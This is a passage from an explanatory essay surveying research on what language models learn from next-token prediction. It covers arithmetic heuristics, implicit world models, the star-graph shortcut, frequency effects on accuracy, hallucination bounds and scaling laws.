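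The model doesn't memorise sums in the ordinary sense, because 3,200 neurons can't hold a separate entry for each of the about half a million additions of whole numbers with a total of at most 1,000. It doesn't use the method children learn at school either. When the model got a sum wrong, it usually had plenty of relevant rules, but their combined contribution to the right answer was weaker.

A bag of heuristics should work for many sums that never appeared in the corpus, if they fall within the ranges the rules cover. A rule for results between 150 and 180 doesn't help when the result is 15,000. Nikankin and colleagues didn't test sums that large, because they used only numbers that the models process as single tokens. They also caution that a model whose tokenizer splits numbers into digits might add differently.

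In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the answer, while the other computes that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combines these results to get 95.

Combining an estimate of a sum with its last digit gives an exact answer only if the estimate is precise enough. Suppose the estimate is accurate to within 5%. For a sum of 95, only one number in that range ends in 5. For a sum of 9,500, about 95 numbers in the range have the correct last digit, so the model would need some other way to get the middle digits.

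Researchers have also found trigonometry in language models. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, a curve that circles as it advances, and add two numbers by manipulating their helices. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes an addition module that solves several modular sums at once. For 6 + 8, it computes the answer as 0 modulo 2, 4 modulo 5 and 4 modulo 10. These results fix only the last digit, so the module needs larger moduli, or some other sign of size, to tell 14 from 24.

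Nikankin and colleagues consider the trigonometric account a partial view of a larger collection of rules. The two descriptions overlap, since a neuron that responds to even numbers also detects a cycle of length two. Using trigonometry doesn't make a model reliable. GPT-J, for example, gets only 80.5% of two-digit additions right, according to IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics.

### Taxi routes and the map they imply

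Another way to test what a network has learned is to check whether its outputs fit any single consistent picture of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. Each route listed a start, a destination and a series of directions such as "north" and "east". The networks received only these routes, not the true map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

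The networks did very well by the usual measures. Almost 100% of the turns they ranked most likely were legal, and 96% to 99% of the complete routes they generated were valid. The network trained on shortest paths found the shortest path for 97% of new pairs of start and destination.

A model's legal next moves are weak evidence that it has a correct map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

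Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer continuations. Two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same continuations. On a measure of this where the true map scores 1, the network trained on shortest paths scored 0.10. A second network, trained on shortest paths with some random variation in the street lengths, scored 0.05, and a third, trained on random walks through the city, scored 0.50. Even for the third network, the map they reconstructed from its routes had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. Random errors at the same rate did much less damage to a map reconstructed from correct routes, so the network hadn't simply learned the right map and made occasional errors.

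The practical consequences appeared when the researchers forced the networks to take detours. At random moments, they replaced the turn a network had chosen with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability.

| Training routes | Valid routes, no detours | Detours at 1% of turns | Detours at 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths with variation | 96% | 64% | 4% |
| Random walks | 99% | 100% | 100% |

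A detour puts the network trained on shortest paths in a situation that its training routes never contained, because shortest paths don't include wrong turns. Random walks include many odd turns, and the network trained on them failed often only when detours became extremely frequent. It still completed 51% of routes when detours replaced three in four turns.

That network also had the most data, 4.7 billion tokens, but the variety of its routes probably mattered more than their number. The routes with varied street lengths came to 1.7 billion tokens, 14 times as many as the plain shortest paths, yet the network trained on them handled detours no better than the one trained on the shortest paths.

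### Planetary orbits and the law of gravity

Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by gravity, which also accounts for much else. In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law of gravity. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. On new systems its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

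Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to output the strength of the gravitational force, and searched for a formula that summarised its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered the correct law every time when they applied it to a simple predictor that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

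Learning to predict orbits accurately therefore didn't bias the network towards Newtonian mechanics when it was trained further on a related task. This result only tests transfer, so the network might still compute something sensible when it predicts orbits.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the failure to design choices. The original network read each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring positions were no more related than any others, so the network had to learn from data which positions were close together, and it learned this only roughly. Without accurate distances, it could hardly compute a force that depends on distance.

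Liu and colleagues gave their transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training, so that small errors didn't build up. They then varied how many earlier positions the network could use. With 100 positions, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse off its internal activity almost perfectly, and the force less well. With two positions it was the other way round. Two positions are enough for a Newtonian prediction, because

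$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} - (\Delta t)^2\,\frac{GM\,\mathbf{r}_t}{|\mathbf{r}_t|^3},$$

where $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the planet's position relative to the sun at time $t$, $\Delta t$ is the time between observations, and $GM$ sets the strength of the sun's gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun.

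The network with the longer context had the lower prediction error. Fitting an ellipse to many points averages out noise, and every planet in the data followed an ellipse, so nothing in the loss favoured the more general law. If a second star passed by, the planet would leave its ellipse, but the force law would still apply. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would handle such cases better. Their simulations also used the same $GM$ throughout, whereas the masses in the earlier study varied. Being able to read a quantity off a network's activity also doesn't prove that the network uses it.

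### A shortcut that next-token training creates

In all these cases the network did well on text like its training data. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed their path-finding task to show that next-token training can fail even on such text. The task uses a star-shaped graph, with several arms leading out from a central start. The prompt lists all the connections in random order, followed by the start and a goal at the end of one arm. The network has to output the path between them.

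Suppose the start is 7, the arms are 7→12→31→45 and 7→60→8→22, and the goal is 45. The correct output is 7, 12, 31, 45. An easy method is to work backwards from the goal: 45 comes after 31, which comes after 12, which comes after 7. Training goes wrong in the following way:

1. Because of teacher forcing, the network already has the correct 12 in front of it when it predicts 31, so it only needs to find the connection that starts with 12.
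2. The network quickly learns this lookup. Its loss on every token after 12 falls to almost zero, so those tokens no longer provide any pressure to learn the backward method.
3. Only the choice between 12 and 60 still requires planning. To get it right, the network has to put together the whole chain of backward steps at once, and a chain with one wrong step does no better than a guess. Gradient descent has no partial success to build on.
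4. The network memorises the first choice for each training graph. On a new graph it picks an arm at random and follows it to the end.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained networks on 200,000 graphs until the networks fitted them perfectly, and continued training some for up to 500 passes through the data in case generalisation was delayed. On new graphs of the same shape and size, accuracy was about $1/d$ for graphs with $d$ arms, or 50% for two arms and 20% for five. When the researchers supplied a wrong first step, the networks nearly always followed that arm to its end, as a network using the lookup rule would.

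The network could represent a solution. When Bachmann and Nagarajan reversed the target, so that the output began with the goal, predicting each token became a simple lookup, and even small networks trained from scratch learned the task. They also tried hiding the true earlier tokens during training, which removes the shortcut. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but on most graphs the networks couldn't fit even the training data.

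Later methods do better by making the network predict further ahead. *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025) reports solving the task across a range of star graphs by training a version of GPT-2 to predict tokens beyond the next one. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) also trains the network to predict its own next internal state, and suggests that this helps it find general solutions when data is limited. According to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), it was still an open question whether plain teacher forcing can ever teach the task.

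Most text isn't like a star graph, and a corpus often includes explanations that state the missing steps. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture, but haven't tested, that stories could cause a similar problem, since a writer may have to work out the backstory before writing the conflict, even when the conflict appears first in the text.

### Longer inputs

A network generalises in length if it succeeds on longer examples of a task than those it trained on. Testing for this distinguishes general procedures from special-case rules quite well, because a network that has learned a separate rule for each digit position has no rule for positions beyond those in training.

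Addition is hard for a language model because people write numbers with the most significant digit first. The first digit of 49,995 + 4 is 4, but the first digit of 49,995 + 5 is 5, so the network has to work through every carry before it outputs anything. If it writes the digits in reverse, each one depends only on two input digits and one carry. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite earlier work that reversed sums for this reason.

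In 2023 Hattie Zhou and colleagues proposed a general explanation, the RASP-generalisation conjecture. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to what a transformer's layers can do, such as comparing all positions in a text at once and collecting information from those that match. The conjecture is that transformers tend to generalise to inputs longer than those in training when a short RASP program solves the task for inputs of every length.

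To copy a list without repeated items, for example, the program searches the original list for the item it has just written, then writes the next one. This works equally well for ten items or a thousand. If items repeat, the search finds several matches, and the program must also keep track of its place. So tasks that seem equally simple to a person can differ greatly in difficulty for a transformer. Zhou and colleagues found that the conjecture fitted most known results on algorithmic tasks, and used it to choose formats in which networks added longer numbers correctly.

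The conjecture describes a tendency, and "short" has no exact threshold. It also does not guarantee that the short program a network learns is the one its developers wanted. For example, the lookup in the star graph is a short program that would follow an arm of any length, even when that arm is the wrong one.

### Do small networks resemble large ones?

Most of these experiments trained small networks on one narrow task. A large model's corpus contains many related tasks, so training may favor a procedure that works on several of them over a rule that works on only one. The taxi experiment supports this to some extent, since the network trained on the most varied routes was the most robust.

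There is also direct evidence that some findings don't carry over. *Omnigrok* (2022) reported delayed generalisation in networks trained on images, film reviews and molecules, but in a slightly unusual set-up, and the effect was weaker than in arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues followed Pythia-6.9B through most of its training and found no switch from one arithmetic method to another. The model gradually added more rules of thumb, which accounted for most of its correct answers at every stage examined.

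The difference that result shows between small and large networks is not reassuring, because the large model never reached a procedure as general as the small network's. Nikankin and colleagues found the same kind of rules in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Vafa and colleagues' 2024 study also tested GPT-4 on puzzles about three people in three seats, and it solved every puzzle that had a unique answer. But when two different sets of clues left the same seatings possible, GPT-4 often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed. It scored 0.21, where a consistent solver would score 1.

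The 2025 orbit study tested three reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions and ten values of the force, and had to predict the remaining force values. Most of the predictions were poor, although these models can state Newton's law. The models weren't told that the numbers were forces, so they may have known the physics but failed to recognise the problem.

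Work from 2026 hasn't settled how far the small experiments apply to large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes grokking research as the most complete demonstration of how to track a mechanism as it forms, but most new grokking studies still use modular arithmetic. Liu and colleagues' orbit experiments were also small, though they suggest that tokenisation was one cause of the original failure. Large language models also start training with unrelated internal representations for tokens with similar meanings.

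## How the frequency of material in the corpus shapes accuracy

Outsiders can predict some of a large model's mistakes because they know the task its developers trained it on and roughly what text they used, even though they rarely know which procedures it has learned. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) derived and tested such predictions in *Embers of Autoregression*. Autoregression means predicting each token from the ones before it, and the "embers" are traces of that training in a model's performance on other tasks.

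McCoy and colleagues use a method from biology and cognitive science. They work out which problem shaped a system, then use that to predict its strengths and weaknesses. Clark's nutcracker, which stores thousands of seeds a year and has to find them months later, has better spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend much less on stored seeds. People are prone to back pain partly because the mammalian spine evolved for walking on four legs. The problem that shaped language models was predicting internet text, so McCoy and colleagues expected a model's accuracy to depend on how common things are in that text, even in tasks with a single right answer that has nothing to do with frequency. They predicted that a model would do better on a common task than on an equally complex rare one, and better when the right answer is a probable piece of text. They expected a probable input to help too,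 but less.

### Why a probable answer is easier

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Internet forums often use a shift of 13, called rot-13, to hide spoilers. A shift of 2 is no harder to decode by hand, but rot-13 is about 60 times as common in internet text, so a model trains on far more examples of it.

The effect of the answer's probability is less obvious, since only one answer is correct. McCoy and colleagues explain it with Bayes' rule:

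$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{input}) \;\propto\; P(\text{input} \mid \text{answer}) \times P(\text{answer}).$$

Here $P(\text{input} \mid \text{answer})$ is the probability of this coded text if the answer is right, and $P(\text{answer})$ is the probability of the answer as a piece of text. If a decoder models the cipher perfectly, $P(\text{input} \mid \text{answer})$ is zero for every wrong answer, so $P(\text{answer})$ makes no difference. A network's estimates are rarely exactly zero, so a common wrong answer can score higher than a rare right one.

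Suppose a model is decoding rot-13 and reaches "rzvg", which stands for "emit". The code for "exit" is "rkvg", which differs by one letter. Suppose also that "exit" is 50 times as probable as "emit" at this point in the sentence, and that the model treats "rzvg" as 30 times as likely to come from "emit" as from "exit". The odds are then 30 to 50, so "emit" gets a probability of only 37.5%. If the model always picks the most probable word, it will wrongly write "exit". If the coded word is "rkvg" instead, ratios of the same size both favor "exit", which gets a probability of 99.9%.

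| How strongly the coded letters favour the right word | Probability of the right word if it is "exit" | Probability of the right word if it is "emit" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 (a rare cipher) | 99.6% | 9% |
| 30 to 1 | 99.9% | 38% |
| 5,000 to 1 (near-perfect knowledge) | over 99.9% | 99% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how the effects interact. Less training on a cipher lowers accuracy most when the answer is improbable, and this loss almost disappears once the model has had enough training on the cipher. McCoy and colleagues argue that any system that predicts text well should behave roughly as if it calculated these two factors separately, but they don't claim that a network actually does so.

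The probability of the input can also affect accuracy, because a model may learn common inputs better than rare ones. For example, it has probably seen the coded form of "time" more often than that of "emit". This helps only in tasks where experience with particular inputs is useful, whereas the probability of the answer matters whenever the model is at all uncertain.

### The results for GPT-4

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. To vary the probability of a sentence, they took 100 sentences from a news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some words with improbable ones of the same length, which gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" Then they shuffled all but the first and last words to make a third, even less probable set. Someone decoding the sentences letter by letter would find all three sets equally easy.

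The table gives some of GPT-4's results. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, report the counting scores.

| Task | What varied | Accuracy, more probable case | Accuracy, less probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | Answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Answer | 97% | 53% |
| Counting letters | Answer (30 or 29) | 97% | 17% |
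| Encoding in rot-13 | Input | 21% | 11% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Version of the task | 42% | 23% |

The counting result is the hardest to explain without frequency, because counting 29 letters should be no harder than counting 30, but writers use the number 30 much more often. Many of the cipher errors also seem to drift towards plausible English. GPT-4 decoded "Well, if they don't come, so be it" correctly from rot-13, but with a shift of 2 it produced "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it." With a shift of 12, it decoded a remark about something not planned from the beginning as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

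GPT-4 showed a similar contrast in arithmetic. It correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

Tokenization seems unlikely to explain the cipher errors, even though the models receive text as fragments of words rather than letters. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that each formed a single token, it got 99.9% right. Their very simple prompts probably lowered all the scores, but this matters little for their argument, because they were comparing pairs of conditions and never claimed that a model couldn't do the tasks.

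### What changed with later models

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their GPT-4 tests on an early version of OpenAI's o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. They found that the gap in accuracy between common and rare tasks had nearly closed. For example, o1 scored 100% on forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% on forming them from the second letters, a variant that is rare on the internet and on which earlier models had done much worse.

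Near-perfect scores can hide a difference, so two of the tasks were made harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It decoded ciphers with shifts of 13 and 12 about equally well when the answer was a probable sentence, but did worse on the shift of 12 when the answer was less probable. The invented "emit" example shows the same interaction. o1 also used far more reasoning tokens on the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks, even where its accuracy was the same. Its token use was almost the same within each of the other three pairs of tasks.

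The probability of the answer still had a large effect on o1's accuracy. On ciphers, o1 was right 92% of the time for the most probable answers and 47% for the least probable. It was far more accurate than GPT-4 on both groups, but its gap of 45 percentage points was larger than GPT-4's gap of 38.

Later results confirm that strong models can handle rare versions of a simple task. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested models on decoding seven-letter words with every shift from 1 to 25. With a basic prompt to reason step by step, GPT-4o got 79.5% right and o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, got 98.4%. Since 24 of the 25 shifts are not rot-13, their rarity can't have lowered o3-mini's accuracy by more than a point or two on average. But all the words came from the most probable group, so we can't tell from this test whether improbable answers remained harder.

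Models from 2026 show traces of the answer effect. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical items in a string. Every model whose limit they could measure counted reliably up to some length and then failed abruptly. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Beyond the limit, answers that were wrong by more than ten tended to be one of a few round numbers, whatever the true count. This is what one would expect from a model that can no longer count accurately and outputs numbers people often write, much as GPT-4 favoured 30 over 29. Some errors need a different explanation. Gemini 3.7 Flash's answers were often exactly 100 too low, and subtracting 100 from a count does not make it rounder.

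On simple tasks, the best reasoning models are now almost as accurate when the task is rare as when it is common. The bias towards probable answers has lasted longer, but it causes mistakes only where a model is uncertain, and newer models are uncertain about fewer simple tasks. The o1 figures date from 2024, so they are a poor guide to the size of the gap in today's leading systems.

### Familiar questions under a changed rule

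When a question is familiar but its rule has changed, the answer under the usual rule competes with the right one. It is a much stronger competitor than the wrong answer in a cipher, which is usually just a more plausible phrase. Wu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on tasks with altered premises, including addition in base nine. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) gives the example of 27 + 62. In base nine, 7 + 2 makes nine, so you write 0 and carry 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 makes another nine, which gives 100. In ordinary text, "27 + 62 =" is nearly always followed by 89.

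The corpus thus gives the model much more practice with the old rule and also makes the old answer more probable. The "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 would presumably favour 89 as well. GPT-4 often failed such tests although it could do the ordinary versions. *Executable Counterfactuals* points out, though, that changing the base doesn't require inferring any hidden facts. The question states the new rule, and the model only has to apply it.

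This may be why written-out reasoning helps so much with this kind of change. To add 27 and 62 in base nine, a model can convert them to 25 and 56 in base ten, add those to get 81, and convert the sum back to 100 in base nine. Each step is a familiar calculation, even though the original question is unusual. The o1 results on second-letter acronyms also suggest that a rule change can stop being a serious obstacle if the new procedure is short and easy to state. They don't show how well current models do in base nine, or when a changed rule affects hundreds of steps.

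### Frequency ranks difficulty but does not measure it

McCoy and colleagues predict which of two tasks or examples will be harder, but not by how much. Their argument does not imply a gap of 38 percentage points on ciphers, or that reversing a list should be so much easier than decoding a cipher. The shift of 13 is over 100 times as common in internet text as the shift of 12. A difference of that kind went with a large gap in accuracy in GPT-4 but almost none in o1, at least when the answers were probable.

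As the Bayesian example shows, calculating the accuracy requires knowing how strongly the input favours the right answer in the model's estimate. That depends on what the model has learned, and it can't be determined by counting examples in the corpus. A developer testing a new model on a rare cipher can predict that it won't do better than on rot-13, but that prediction is as consistent with scores of 98% on both ciphers as with 51% on rot-13 and 5% on the rare one.

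The ranking also applies only to tasks of similar complexity, because frequency alone doesn't predict whether a rare but easy task will be harder than a common but difficult one. Once developers add other kinds of training, next-token prediction is no longer the only objective shaping the model. McCoy and colleagues say in their study of o1 that a complete analysis has to consider every kind of optimisation the system has been through.

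### Unseen combinations of known facts

Zhang and Chen (2026) generated their own corpus for *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*. This let them work out exactly how much a model gains by reproducing the corpus's accidental frequencies, which nobody can do with a natural corpus. They asked whether a model that learns "the mother of *a* is *b*" and "the birthplace of *b* is *c*" can then give the birthplace of *a*'s mother without writing down who the mother is.

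The artificial world has two separate groups, A and B, with 500 entities each. Every entity has ten relations, each leading to another entity in the same group. The training text contains all 10,000 single facts from both groups and 10,000 sentences that each combine two facts about group A. The test consists of combined questions about group B, so the model has stored every fact it needs but has never encountered a combination involving those entities.

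An eight-layer transformer and two designs that run the same layers twice never got more than 1.2% of these questions right. Zhang and Chen then built a design that turns its prediction of the intermediate entity back into an ordinary word representation between the two passes. The most reliable version ended at 99% on group B, averaged over six runs, when they trained it to predict only the final answers. When they trained the same network to predict every token, as language models do, its accuracy peaked at 78% and then fell to 49%, with individual runs ending between 14% and 86%.

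To find out why, they divided the next-token loss into three parts. Write $p_{\text{train}}$ for the frequencies with which each word follows a context $x$ in the training text, and $q$ for the model's probabilities. Let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the predictions of an even-handed reference model, which knows all the facts but treats every entity alike. Then

$$L = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\, H(p_{\text{train}})}_{\text{entropy}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{train}} \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})}_{R} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{train}}} \ln \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}}_{\Delta}.$$

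Only $\Delta$ depends on the model. It is zero if the model makes the same predictions as the reference, and $-R$ if the model reproduces the training frequencies exactly, like the lookup table. So $R$ is the reduction in loss that a model can get by copying chance frequencies in its corpus. Suppose "*a*'s mother's" occurs twice in the training text, once before "birthplace" and once before "employer". The reference model gives each of the mother's ten relations a probability of 0.1, so its loss on the next word is 2.30 nats. A model that copies the frequencies gives each of the two observed words a probability of 0.5, so its loss is 0.69 nats, which is 1.61 nats lower.

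$R$ was 2.03 nats per combined training sentence. The choice of the second relation accounted for 1.37 of this, and another 0.35 arose because the training text never follows a description of a group B entity with a second relation. The test consists entirely of such continuations, so one would expect copying the training frequencies to be the cause of the low accuracy.

Zhang and Chen tested this by changing the targets at the three positions where the context doesn't determine the next word. Replacing the word that occurred with the training frequencies removes the random variation between examples. Using the reference probabilities instead also removes any pressure to copy the frequencies.

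| Target at the undetermined positions | Peak accuracy on group B | Final accuracy on group B |
|---|---|---|
| The word that occurred (ordinary training) | 78% | 49% |
| The training frequencies | 93% | 73% |
| The reference probabilities | 93% | 58% |
| None (training on answers only) | 99% | 99% |

Removing the random variation improved accuracy. Removing the pressure to copy frequencies as well brought no further gain, and the average final accuracy was lower. This experiment therefore doesn't support the obvious explanation, that the pressure to copy frequencies reduces accuracy, even though copying them would have lowered the loss substantially.

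Having to predict the other words in the combined sentences at all caused the decline in accuracy. When Zhang and Chen kept the reference probabilities but trained the network to predict only the answer in those sentences, accuracy stayed at 99% or above in all six runs. During the decline, the network still answered every individual fact about group B correctly and usually found the intermediate entity, but it could no longer take the second step from there. The reason is unknown.

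As in the star-graph task, the network can represent a general solution, but ordinary next-token targets make it harder to learn. The networks had only a few million parameters, and their input followed a single sentence pattern. With a different way of encoding word positions, even training on answers alone ended at 82%. Large language models may not have the same problem, and if they do, they can avoid it by writing down the intermediate entity.

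### Facts that occur only once

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, frequency gives an approximate error rate. A person's name doesn't determine their birthday, so a model that hasn't seen the date can only guess. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) links the rate of false statements to the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to models that are asked questions and may answer "I don't know".

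Suppose a corpus contains $N$ true statements of people's birthdays. An idea that goes back to Alan Turing lets us estimate how often a new statement from the same source will be about someone whose birthday isn't in the corpus. When we hide one of the $N$ statements at random, the rest of the corpus lacks that person's birthday only if the person was mentioned exactly once. The chance of this is $s$, the number of people mentioned exactly once divided by $N$. A new statement is much like a hidden one, so $s$ is also roughly the chance that it is about someone whose birthday isn't in the corpus.

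If a model names a date for one of these missing people, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. It could avoid the error by declining to answer, but text that begins "She was born on" nearly always continues with a date. A base model that declined more often than writers in its corpus do would have a higher loss. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, as when it rains on about 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. The theorem requires only a weak form of calibration. Let $\delta$ be the difference between how often the model assigns a probability above some threshold to its responses and how often it does so for responses from the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ equals the rate at which the loss would change if all the probabilities above the threshold were scaled by the same factor. That rate is zero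 at a minimum of the loss, so pretraining should leave $\delta$ small.

With 364 wrong dates for every person, the bound on the error rate is

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

which holds with a probability of at least 99%. Take a corpus with 100 million birthday statements, 20 million of them about people who come up only once. Then $s$ is 20%, and the two corrections are 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model must therefore give a false date at least 18.0% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get close to this limit, with an error rate of at most 20.1% in this example.

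A model with a perfect memory would know the birthdays of all 20 million people mentioned once, so the 20% figure doesn't imply that models get those people wrong. Such a model would err only on people who never came up, and the number of people mentioned once serves only to estimate how common questions about them are. The 20% is also an average over questions that arise as often as they do in the corpus. On a quiz about people missing from the corpus, a base model that always named a date would be wrong almost every time.

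The bound gives no information about facts that are repeated often, such as the capitals of countries, and models rarely get those wrong. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for pretraining to produce errors on repeated facts or in arithmetic. Models still make such errors, and have been notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though real ones usually appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Those errors come from how the network represents what it has learned, not from missing information.

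The formula is less exact outside the idealised setting. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tried to turn the bound into an equation with measured coefficients, but these varied a lot with the type of model, its size and the data. The study therefore relies on the direction of the relationship. False statements are more common when more facts appear only once in the training data, and when the model is better calibrated.

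Post-training can break the link between how rarely a fact appears in the corpus and how often the model gets it wrong, because the finished model need not keep the calibration it had after pretraining. Post-training can't enable a model to predict a birthday that the corpus doesn't record, but it can teach the model to say that it doesn't know. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined to answer 1% of them, got 75% wrong and got 24% right. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 26% wrong and got 22% right. Ranking the two by accuracy would put o4-mini slightly ahead, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

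In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in four leading models from late 2025. They had each model answer every SimpleQA question twice and decline if it judged its two answers inconsistent. For GPT-5, this cut the share of wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but also cut the share of correct ones from 49% to 42%. Most popular benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for declining, so a developer who adopted the method would lose points on them. When they told the models in advance that declining would earn half a point, the method improved the scores of all four.

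## How well average prediction error forecasts capability

Developers can forecast a new model's average loss quite accurately before training it. But they mostly care about what the model will be able to do, and the loss predicts that much less reliably, even for familiar tasks.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula for how the loss falls as developers use larger networks and more text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted one to more than 400 training runs:

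$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The best fit had $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$, with the loss in nats per token. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text. The other two terms are the extra loss from a finite network and a finite amount of text.

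| Parameters | Training tokens | Extra loss from finite network | Extra loss from finite text | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.354 | 0.536 | 2.58 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 0.034 | 0.077 | 1.80 |

Doubling the network's size removes about 21% of the network term, and doubling the amount of text removes about 18% of the text term, so the predicted loss falls smoothly. Progress is also slow, since the largest model in the table takes about a million times as much computation as the smallest.

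The constants hold only for one network design, training method and corpus, and developers keep improving all three. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and corpora of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient over that period, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient.

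The formula has no term for any particular ability, and average loss can fall smoothly even when skills appear suddenly. This would happen if a model learned thousands of skills abruptly, each at a different point and each affecting a tiny share of tokens. A developer can therefore be confident that the next model's loss will fall from 1.94 to 1.80 without knowing which new skills will account for the drop.

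### From loss to a test score

Some apparent jumps in ability come from how researchers score a test, as Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns credit only if all ten are right. If a model's chance of getting each token right rises from 70% to 90% and then to 97%, its score rises from 3% to 35% to 74%. Its loss per token falls gently, from 0.36 to 0.11 to 0.03 nats.

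Multiple-choice tests are harder to forecast. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer and another group of colleagues studied five families of models on twelve such tests. They followed the calculation from the probability of the correct answer to the final score, and found that each step weakened the relationship between performance and the amount of computation used in training. These invented figures for one question with four options show how that can happen:

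| | Probability of the correct option | Probabilities of the three wrong options | Loss on the correct option | Correct option's share among the four | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.02 | 0.03, 0.005, 0.005 | 3.91 | 33% | 0 |
| Medium model | 0.20 | 0.25, 0.03, 0.02 | 1.61 | 40% | 0 |
| Large model | 0.25 | 0.20, 0.03, 0.02 | 1.39 | 50% | 1 |

Between the small and medium models, the loss falls by 2.3 nats and the score stays at 0. The loss then falls by only 0.22 nats, and the score rises to 1. The score depends on which option is most probable, so forecasting it requires forecasting the probabilities of a few specific wrong answers as well as the correct one. The average loss on a corpus contains hardly any information about the probabilities of those wrong answers.

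One model can have a lower loss than another and still score lower. For example, a model might always give the correct option a probability of 0.4 and each of four wrong options 0.15. It answers every question correctly, with a loss of 0.92. Another model gives the correct option 0.99 on 80% of the questions and 0.1 on the rest, where it assigns a wrong option a higher probability. It scores only 80%, but its loss is 0.47 because it is so confident when it is right.

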